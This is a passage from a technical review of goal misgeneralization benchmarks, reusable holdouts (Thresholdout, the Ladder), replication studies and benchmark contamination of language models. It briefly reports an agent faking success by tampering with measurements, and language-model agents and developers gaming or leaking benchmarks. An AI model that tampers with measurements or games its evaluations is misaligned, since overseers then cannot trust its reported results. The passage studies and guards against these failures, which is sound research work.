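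Aligned AI's team later published a version of ACE for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). This version replaces the fixed assumption with an adjustable lower bound on the mix rate. It trains two heads, selects the unlabelled images on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on only those images. With a lower bound of 50%, split evenly between the two kinds of conflict, it selects 16 images of each kind from a batch of 64. If the bound is no higher than the true mix rate, the correct pair of classifiers achieves the lowest possible loss.

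Daniels and colleagues tested the method on six datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With a bound of 10%, ACE did best at a mix rate of 10% and worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. The choice of bound also mattered on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst, ACE scored 70.9% with the higher bound and 53.9% with the lower one, while DivDis scored 67.7% and ordinary training 51.1%.

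A developer facing an unknown shift would not know which bound to use. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several and keeping the highest one that does not make the validation loss much worse. This rule needs no labels from the new data and is meant to work without knowledge of the test. However, they used the true mix rates and test results to choose the threshold for "much worse", which they call ad hoc.

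The six datasets are a wider test than CoinRun, and outsiders can use the published algorithm to run more tests. But all six are built so that two features agree in the labelled data and differ in unlabelled data that the method can use. Daniels and colleagues did not rerun CoinRun or HappyFaces.

They departed most from this pattern with *measurement tampering*, where a system must tell real successes from ones an agent has faked by tampering with the measurements. The untrusted cases were also harder in general, which added a second kind of shift. ACE beat the simple baselines on both datasets tested, but a method that looks for traces of tampering did best on both, with ACE within a point of it on one. ACE also benefited from the team's knowledge that the agent never tampered when the outcome was really good, which let them train for only one of the two possible kinds of disagreement.

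### Whether using such knowledge is cheating

In the online discussion of *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, a reader asked what would stop people from cropping the HappyFaces images and training one classifier on the face and another on the word. The training labels are correct for both, so this would work at any mix rate, including zero, and would need no unlabelled images. The answer in the thread was to ask people not to cheat this way, since they would be using their own knowledge of what the features are.

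A commenter called Koen agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark of generic ability. But Koen argued that a customer buying a safety product from a startup should prefer one that encodes a lot of knowledge of its domain, since in that setting such knowledge is "an expected part of safety engineering".

Both positions are right, because they concern different questions. Testing a method's general ability means finding out whether it would work under a shift that nobody had described to its developers, while a safety engineer needs to know whether a particular system will behave as intended in the conditions it is likely to meet. The difference matters in a medical case that Lee and colleagues mention. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients. An engineer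 who knows this can mask the drains, and a hospital should want that done. The improved accuracy is good evidence about how the classifier will perform on untreated patients, but almost no evidence about whether the engineer's method would catch the next misleading cue.

In its reply, Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers with domain knowledge. It intended HappyFaces as a toy model of a tool to help those engineers when features that were correlated in training unexpectedly stopped being correlated in a deployed system. Cropping has to be prohibited for that purpose, because engineers cannot crop out a feature they have not thought of.

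Cropping is only the most obvious use of such knowledge. Koen also suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters, using the labelled set to identify the two ordinary ones, and pairing these with the other two in both possible ways. This requires no knowledge of faces or words, but does require knowing that there are two features with two values each. The methods differ in how much they assume:

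| Method | Assumption about the shifted images |
|---|---|
| Cropping | The features are a face and a word, in known parts of the image |
| Four clusters | There are two features, each with two values |
| DivDis | The features are statistically independent |
| D-BAT | The features always conflict |
| ACE for classifiers | The features conflict in at least a chosen share of images |

The later assumptions hold for many more shifts than the first, so success with them is better evidence of generality. They can still fail, for example when a shift involves a feature missing from the unlabelled images.

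A contest modelled on HappyFaces had to make this distinction in its rules. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) used old and young faces marked "old" or "young", with 20,000 labelled images and about 70,000 unlabelled ones. The contest was a variant of HappyFaces, not a replication, and used only a 50% mix rate, the setting that suits DivDis. Even so, DivDis reached 64% after training on a subset of the data, where reading the word would score 50%. On a companion dataset with hair colour in place of age, it reached 97%, so changing the intended feature was enough to make an apparently solved problem largely unsolved.

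The rules banned hand labelling, outside datasets and most pretrained models, and required winners to submit their code. A commenter on EffiSciences' *New hackathon*, the contest's announcement, asked whether it would count as hand labelling if an entrant looked through a permitted pretrained network, selected the internal signals likely to respond to faces but not to text, and trained a classifier on them. Inspecting the code would catch cropping but may not reveal why an entrant chose particular signals or settings.

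Entrants could also submit to the leaderboard several times to find out which of their hypotheses was intended. Choosing between two classifiers takes only one or two submissions, but further submissions would let an entrant tune everything else on the test images.

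## Reusable holdouts

Entrants in the EffiSciences contest could use each leaderboard score to design their next submission. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*, which means choosing what to try next after seeing earlier results on the same data. Since 2015, researchers have designed holdouts that still give accurate scores when reused this way. These holdouts protect against sample overfitting but not shift overfitting, because their guarantees cover only the distribution that produced the holdout.

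### How scores leak information about the test items

Suppose that developers settle on k methods before an organizer draws n test items. The true score of a method is its average over the whole distribution from which the items come. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that at least one of the k measured scores misses its true value by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

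To keep 1,000 scores within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the organizer needs about 2,120 items. For a million scores, the organizer would need only about 3,500.

The inequality no longer applies once developers use earlier scores to choose later methods, because the methods then depend on the items. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the organizer returns exact scores, the number of items needed can grow in proportion to the number of score requests, or queries. A single round of adaptation can be enough to produce a measured score far from the true score. A developer first submits enough fixed queries to reconstruct nearly the whole test set, then chooses one more query based on the results.

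An analyst can also overfit without meaning to. The same six researchers simulated this in a second paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their analyst had 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes. Attributes and labels were random and unrelated, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on both sets and kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were each at least one standard deviation from zero. The classifier then predicted the label by a vote of the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations. Its reported accuracy was over 63% on both sets.

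Simple arithmetic reproduces this figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the check by chance. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, too weak to be useful by itself, but the analyst has picked attributes whose correlations are all in the right direction on the holdout points. Their combined effect shifts the total towards the correct label by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to get 63% of the points right. The holdout no longer measures the classifier fairly because the analyst has already used it to choose the attributes.

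### Thresholdout

The second paper's remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the holdout. The developer may do anything with the training set but can consult the holdout only through queries. A query assigns each item a number between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a method answers the item correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is then the method's accuracy. The organizer sets a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, and the algorithm runs as follows:

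1. Before the first query, add random noise to T. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and has scale 2σ.
2. For each query, check the budget. If it has fallen below 1, refuse to answer.
3. Otherwise, compute the query's average on the training set and on the holdout, and add fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold for this comparison.
4. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
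5. If they differ by more, return the holdout average with noise of scale σ, subtract 1 from the budget, and draw new noise for T.

For example, suppose T is 0.04 and the noise is small. If a method has 81% accuracy in training and 80% on the holdout, the developer receives the answer 81% and learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If a method has 90% accuracy in training and 78% on the holdout, the developer receives an answer near 78%, which uses up one unit of the budget.

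The noise makes the answers *differentially private*. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one item in its data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Researchers developed this idea to protect individuals' records, but it also limits overfitting. A method overfits to the holdout by exploiting peculiarities of the items in it. If the answers would have been almost equally likely with any one item replaced, they give the developer little information about those peculiarities.

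Anything a developer computes from private answers is also private, so the guarantee holds however the developer uses them. The privacy loss of Thresholdout, ε = 2B/(σn), depends on the budget B but not on the number of queries, because answers that only confirm the training average add nothing to the bound.

The main theorem covers m queries, a tolerated error τ and a failure probability β. It sets T to 3τ/4 and σ to τ/(96 ln(4m/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of the true value, up to the point where B queries have had training averages more than τ/2 from their true values. The holdout must have at least this order of size:

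n = O( ln(m/β) / τ² ) · min{ B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }

The first factor is roughly the holdout size required for m queries if the developer had chosen them all in advance. The second is how many times larger the holdout must be because the developer can choose each query after seeing earlier answers. The required size depends on the number of queries only through logarithms, so a large holdout can answer a very large number of queries if few exceed the threshold.

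However, the notation O(·) hides large constants. Take an error of 0.05, 1,000 queries, a budget of 10 and a failure probability of 0.05. The noise level is σ = 0.05/(96 · ln 80,000), or about 0.000046. The proof uses an eighth of the error, 0.00625, to cover the difference between holdout averages and true averages. The smaller of its two bounds is then

n ≥ 2B / (σ · τ/8) = 20 / (0.000046 × 0.00625) ≈ 69 million items

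At these settings, the organizer would do better to collect a new holdout for every query, about 2.1 million items in total. With a budget of 10, the proven bound for Thresholdout requires fewer items than new holdouts only beyond about 32,000 queries.

In practice, far smaller holdouts may be enough. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with a holdout of 10,000 points, a threshold of 0.04 and a noise setting of 0.01. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 of the attributes carried a real signal. Dwork and colleagues note that these settings are lower than the proof requires and that the proof's values are "not intended for direct application". They also used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. The experiment therefore supports the practical settings against one simple analyst. The theorem covers every possible analyst but requires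 a larger holdout than most benchmarks could provide.

### SparseValidate and yes-or-no answers

A second algorithm from the paper, SparseValidate, gives only yes-or-no answers about the holdout, such as whether a method's accuracy there differs from its training accuracy by more than 2.5 points. It stops after B answers of "yes". Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. If at most 10 of 1,000 answers can be "yes", there are about 2.7 × 10²³ sequences. Each sequence determines which methods the developer would try, so those methods can be worked out without looking at the holdout. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to all of them together, and the required holdout size stays manageable because it depends on the logarithm of their number.

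The drawback is that a developer whose method fails learns only that it failed. But Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) argue in *The Generic Holdout* that a pass or fail is enough for a scientist who wants to avoid false discoveries. Their version limits the number of passes instead of failures, so the scientist can test a very large number of false hypotheses before confirming a few true ones.

### The Ladder

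Competition organizers usually want to display scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a leaderboard for them that has to give an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is a weaker requirement than scoring every submission accurately.

The Ladder works with losses, such as error rates, where lower is better. If a new submission's loss on the holdout beats the displayed loss by more than a step size η, the leaderboard displays the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the displayed loss stays the same. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the displayed loss is 0.20. A submission with a loss of 0.195 leaves the display at 0.20, so its developer doesn't learn that it was slightly better. A submission with a loss of 0.187 changes the display to 0.19.

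Blum and Hardt define leaderboard error as the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the displayed loss and the true loss of the best submission so far. For k submissions, the probability that this error exceeds ε + η is at most

exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4k/η) + 1 )

The proof again counts possible sequences of answers. With a step of 0.02, the displayed loss can improve only about 50 times, so most answers repeat the previous one. With the best choice of step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), even if developers choose all their methods in advance. Halving the error takes about eight times as many items under the Ladder's bound, compared with four times as many under the lower bound.

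The table compares the proven requirements for 1,000 queries, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence.

| Procedure | Holdout items | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Methods all chosen in advance | 2,120 | Every score |
| New holdout for each query | 2.1 million | Every score |
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | 69 million | The training average or a noisy holdout average |
| SparseValidate, gap above 0.025, at most 10 failures | 52,000 | Pass or fail |
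| Ladder, step of 0.02 | 355,000 | The best score so far |

Blum and Hardt also provide a version of the Ladder that sets its step size automatically. They tested it against an attack designed to make the displayed scores as misleading as possible. Scores released in the style of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, quickly lost accuracy as submissions accumulated, but the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On real submissions to one Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm when nobody is attacking it.

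The guarantee weakens if a participant can get separate feedback through several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

It also weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores, and misgeneralization benchmarks should report at least two, in-domain and shifted performance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards whose users can weight the criteria as they like. A submission that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting, so more submissions produce informative answers. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed still grows only with log k, but it grows with √k once the number of criteria is a sufficiently large multiple of log k.

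Allouah and Duchi also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission sent every prompt at random to one of two existing models. After as many as 32,768 submissions, they combined the promising ones by majority vote. They called the result a false winner if it ranked first on the reused test items but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard released only overall scores that set a new record, the attack produced false winners in 49% of trials on average. The rate was 95% when the leaderboard released the task scores of each submission that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development, rather than a deliberate attack, produces false winners.

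### Why the guarantees do not cover a known shift

In a misgeneralization benchmark, the holdout comes from the shifted test distribution. If the Ladder displays 88% accuracy, it guarantees that the best method would score about 88% on fresh items with the same shift. The guarantee does not cover other shifts.

An accurate leaderboard would have shown about 88% instead of 92% for the hypothetical CoinRun agent that heads for anything small and yellow. That agent would still have had a large lead over the ordinary one, although nearly all of that lead was shift overfitting.

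Restricting the feedback further would not help. The inverted guessing that did so well on VQA-CP's yes/no questions needs only the training answers and a description of how the designers split the data, so a developer could write it without making any queries. The rule would stay the same if the organizer replaced every test question with a fresh one. It is therefore perfectly private with respect to the test items, and its high score is accurate for that test distribution. Differential privacy limits what developers can learn from the test items, but they learn about a public shift from the benchmark's documentation.

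*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a similar leak when language models search for programs that score well on a benchmark. In one of the cases it distinguishes, the model gets the information from the task specification, so protecting the test sample does not stop the leak.

Another problem is that Thresholdout treats a gap between training and holdout averages as a sign of overfitting, whereas a misgeneralization benchmark creates such a gap on purpose. For example, the standard model that Teney and colleagues trained on VQA-CP scored 36 points lower on the shifted yes/no questions than on in-domain ones. The threshold in the worked example was 3.75 points, so ten models like this one would exhaust the budget and leave the other 990 queries unanswered.

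The theorem still holds here because it allows any training set, but it covers only the queries made before the budget runs out. An organizer could raise the budget to 1,000 so that every query may exceed the threshold, but the proven bound would then rise to about 6.9 billion items. Nakkiran and Błasiok make a related criticism for data without a shift. They write that the reusable holdout "would quickly become unusable" if an analyst proposes many hypotheses that fit the exploration data but fail on the holdout.

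Dwork and colleagues note that the training set only supplies a first estimate for each query and that the theorem holds for estimates from any other source. One possible fix is therefore to compare the holdout with a reference sample from the shifted distribution rather than with the training set. The two averages would then agree unless the developer had overfitted to the reference sample, so the budget would last much longer.

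This repair works for a public shift because developers already know how the test differs from training. If the shift is sealed, giving developers the reference sample would reveal it. The organizer could keep the sample and release only averages, but accurate averages would also reveal the shift over time. For example, a developer could submit one agent that follows colour and another that follows shape, then infer from their scores which feature had changed. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it is designed to protect individual items while letting analysts learn about the distribution as a whole.

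The Ladder doesn't compare the holdout with training data, so a shift doesn't exhaust it. SparseValidate can also avoid this problem if developers ask whether accuracy on the shifted items exceeds some level. Both suit a benchmark with a public shift and a fixed test set that many developers will query repeatedly. They keep its scores accurate for that test distribution, but the organizer needs other evidence that a method would also handle a different shift.

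### Use in 2025 and 2026

No public AI leaderboard appears to have announced that it runs Thresholdout or the Ladder. Many current rankings draw the kind of distinctions that the Ladder's step size would suppress. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even before any correction for private testing, in which a company tries several versions of a model and publishes the best. On a different platform, Meta tested 27 versions before one Llama 4 release.

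Researchers have used these ideas more with AI agents that improve other systems, because an agent can query one validation set hundreds of times. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude-based research agents a version of the Ladder that returns only one bit, which indicates whether the new model beats the best so far. The agents worked on eight datasets, including census records, images and text. On data the agents never queried, their models matched or slightly beat those of agents that had seen full numerical scores.

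This set-up also gave usable guarantees with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items. Each agent could make at most 50 queries and record at most seven improvements, which leaves about 14 million possible sequences of answers at the seventh improvement. On the five classification datasets, the resulting 95% intervals extended between 0.6 and 2.5 points on either side of the measured accuracy. Validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

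*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar tool called REUSE. In each round, a language model proposes up to eight changes to a classifier, and REUSE reports only which change, if any, it accepted. It requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. In 30 runs of 200 rounds, with 2,000 evaluation items per run, REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of which improved accuracy on separate held-out data. Accepting the best-scoring change in each round led to about 390 acceptances, 75 of which brought no real improvement. The final classifiers improved almost equally, by 7.02 points with REUSE and 7.04 with the simpler rule. A cruder correction that divided the allowed error equally among all possible comparisons also avoided false acceptances, but gained only 2.35 points.

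Some practical systems restrict feedback but have holdouts too small for any such guarantee. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents whose controller returns only the pass rate on a frozen holdout. One round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the largest holdout, which had 19 cases. The paper defends this as evidence of generalization, but the holdout gain is only two more passes. The other holdouts had four to eight cases, and the paper treats their results only as a check for gross failures.

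Bertran et al. and Sun et al. had far more data, but each team drew its validation and final test items from the same distribution, so neither tested whether the agents' improvements would hold under a distribution shift.

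## Repeating the test with fresh samples and with new shifts

Reusable holdouts such as Thresholdout try to prevent overfitting during development, while a replication measures it afterwards. Researchers build a new test, run existing methods on it without further tuning, and compare the scores with the old ones. If they produce the new items the same way as the old ones, the comparison can show sample overfitting. To detect shift overfitting, they must also change how the test differs from training. In either case, scores may drop because the new test is harder, and the best-known replications show how difficult it is to rule that out.

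### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, and commonly tuned their models on the same test images they used for the final score. To find out how much this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could.

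For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate photographs from Flickr that were uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed a given class of object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The researchers chose 10,000 images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

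Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in a sample of 10,000 images explains only about one point of the drop. The models' ranking by accuracy hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues split the difference in a model's error rate L between the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts, where D and D′ are the distributions behind the two sets:

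L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first part is sample overfitting, the effect of adapting to the old test items. The second comes from any difference between the distributions, and the third from chance. A single model's scores cannot separate the first two parts, because nobody can measure L(D) directly.

Scores from many models can help, because later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. If tuning had inflated the scores, the later models should have lost more on the new test. They lost less. The new accuracies lay close to a straight line in the old ones:

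CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A five-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test grew to about 8.5 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptation to the test images was unlikely to explain the drops. They acknowledged that this argument does not rule out overfitting in which tuning inflates every model's score by about the same amount.

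Recht et al. attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder. They showed how easily this can happen by making two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, one from images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 and one from the images that workers picked most often. Compared with the original test, average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on the matched set, −3.2 on the 0.7-threshold set and +2.1 on the most-picked set. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, but changing the rule for selecting images moved average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range across nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

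### A bias from noisy matching

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matched set, meant to be as easy as the original, was harder because ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would pick an image.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips. Flickr's unfiltered candidates are like the second pile, since many are unclear or off topic. A candidate picked by eight of ten workers is therefore more likely to have reached that count by chance than an ImageNet image is, because ImageNet's creators had already removed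 most of the doubtful images.

A simplified model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans higher, in the original dataset. If n workers judge each image, the frequencies in the "matched" set follow the mixture

n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates

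With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers the share would be 9%, and adding more workers would never bring it to zero.

Engstrom and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they repeated the matching with only five of the original workers' judgements per image, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the model predicts. Second, they had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequencies were 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had measured. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom's team screened its workers, but the new images' apparent two-point advantage became a 4.5-point deficit.

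Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had the original's true selection frequencies. Reweighting by the 40-worker estimates cut the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. These estimates are still noisy, so the same bias remains in a weaker form. After correcting for it with a statistical model of the noise, they put the gap at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Noisy matching explains about 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or roughly 70%. The rest could come from sample overfitting, other differences between the image sets, or biases the correction leaves out, such as some workers picking more images than others.

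The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope of the line relating old and new ImageNet accuracy from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so better models no longer clearly gained more on the new test than on the old one. They did not clearly gain less either, so there is still no sign that later models owed their lead to tuning. The old test could still overstate every model's accuracy by the same few points.

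### Kaggle's private scores

To test for uniform inflation, researchers need old and new items that are known to come from the same distribution. Kaggle competitions provide them. The organizer randomly divides the test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which items are in which part. They see only their public score during the competition and learn their private score at the end.

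Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average differences between the two scores were mostly within 2 points and were negative about as often as positive. They also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, which participants had probably tuned hardest. The four most popular of these 34 competitions included one with 35,247 submissions. Public scores for the top tenth overstated private scores in only one of the four, by about a point.

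Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. In one, the organizers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 items, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. They also found traces of real overfitting. In some competitions the gaps were larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but the effects were usually below 1 point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which covers 15 years of the platform, also reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, though some competitions had large discrepancies.

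Even a small effect can decide who wins a prize. In a competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, one team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. But a fall in rank alone is weak evidence of overfitting. If many entrants have nearly equal scores, random differences between the two parts of the test set can reorder them even when nobody has overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks.

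### Fresh questions for language models

The image classifiers in these studies were trained on a fixed set of images, but language models train on text from across the internet, which may include the test questions. Memorizing those questions can inflate scores much more than repeated tuning does. *CoEval* (2026) deliberately trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%. With so few questions, the seven-point gap between the models could be due to chance, but the small model's 26-point drop is too large for that.

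In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) replicated GSM8k, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then tested whether the two sets were comparable. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.83% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

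Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that had overfitted could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still answered more than half of them correctly.

Memorized test questions explain only part of the drop in scores on GSM1k. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training, but the probability that models gave to the GSM8k test questions had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with their drop on GSM1k. One of the most overfitted models gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on information about how to solve the GSM8k problems without including the problems themselves. They also suggest that developers may have collected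 training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen the model version that scored best on it.

This kind of replication becomes less informative when developers train on data similar to the benchmark. Training a model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8k should raise its GSM1k score too, because GSM1k imitates that style. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, warns that this kind of fit can develop even if all developers act in good faith, because the new techniques a field develops to improve on a popular benchmark become specifically suited to that task.

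Evidence from late 2026 suggests that both problems persist. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where test items enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where developers optimize for a benchmark without using its test items. To detect leaks, the researchers gave four base models (models trained only to continue text) a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Some reproduced other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9.1%. The ERNIE model also copied a typo from the benchmark.

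The researchers then recalculated each model's scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models as its average fell from 85.17 to 68.55. This deliberately severe adjustment reduces ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.66%, although the model could presumably solve some of the leaked problems without having seen them. Fresh items would give a better estimate of its ability.

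For benchmaxxing, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports scores on 89 programming tasks before and after another team changed their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This test lies between a fresh sample and a new shift, since the tasks are recognizable but have been altered. The drops may reflect overfitting to the familiar versions, but without a comparison to a model that nobody had tuned for these tasks, we can't rule out that the changed versions are just harder. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5, which is too small a change to mean much with 89 tasks.

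Another option is to replace the private test regularly. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) generates private items from recent research papers, for instance by cutting a passage into four parts and shuffling them, and compares the results with scores on public benchmarks. However, putting a passage back in order is a different task from answering exam questions, so a model may be better at one than the other without having cheated.

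### Why fresh items cannot reveal shift overfitting

The more closely a replication matches the old test distribution, the more faithfully it reproduces the advantage from shift overfitting. In the decomposition by Recht and colleagues, the first term measures how far a score departs from L(D), the error rate on the old test distribution. Shift overfitting lowers L(D) itself, so it does not show up in that term.

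For this reason, the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle do not carry over to a misgeneralization benchmark with a public shift. They show that developers rarely gain much by tuning to particular items in a large test set. A faithful replication of VQA-CP, for example, would probably have produced similarly high scores, because it would contain the same reversed answer frequencies.

A replication can reveal shift overfitting only if it breaks the regularity that the method relies on, as the red coin did in the CoinRun example. A designer therefore needs a way to tell whether a new shift is really different from the old one, and one study of image classifiers found how to measure the difference.

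### Dissimilar corruptions for image classifiers

ImageNet-C tests classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10. Developers often try to make a classifier robust by data augmentation, which means training it on randomly altered copies of its training images. Training on the test corruptions would be cheating, so researchers usually leave those out.

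*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that leaving a benchmark's corruptions out of training is not enough to make them new to a model, because other augmentations can produce similar images. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur. Training on geometric changes of this kind made CIFAR-10 classifiers considerably more accurate on motion-blurred images, while training on colour changes did not.

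To measure such resemblances, they represented each alteration t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier:

f(t) = average over images x of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

Here f̂(x) is the list of numbers that the layer produces for image x. Two alterations are similar if they push these numbers in similar directions by similar amounts. The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation scheme a and a corruption c is then

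d(a, c) = min over sampled augmentations aᵢ of ‖ f(aᵢ) − average f(c) ‖

The measure is the smallest distance between the average of 100 samples of the corruption and any of 100,000 samples from the augmentation scheme. It uses the closest sample rather than the average because a network can learn from rare examples. In a trial that mixed two augmentations, one of them identical to the test corruption, the error stayed low until that augmentation's share was almost zero. The distance between the averages grew throughout as the share fell, so it predicted the error badly.

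Mintun and colleagues made 512 augmentation schemes, one for every possible subset of nine basic image alterations (five geometric and four of colour), and trained a classifier with each. They compared each scheme's distance from a corruption with its classifier's error on that corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally produced fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the distance measure represents it poorly. Published augmentation methods followed the same general trend.

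If a method succeeds because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less with corruptions that look different. To test this, the researchers created 30 new corruptions at ten severities and assembled many candidate benchmarks from them. They required each candidate to be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a classifier with only standard augmentation. From these they chose the ten kinds of corruption that differed most from ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares and patterns of concentric waves. The result is ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "ImageNet-C-bar". They fixed the selection procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed.

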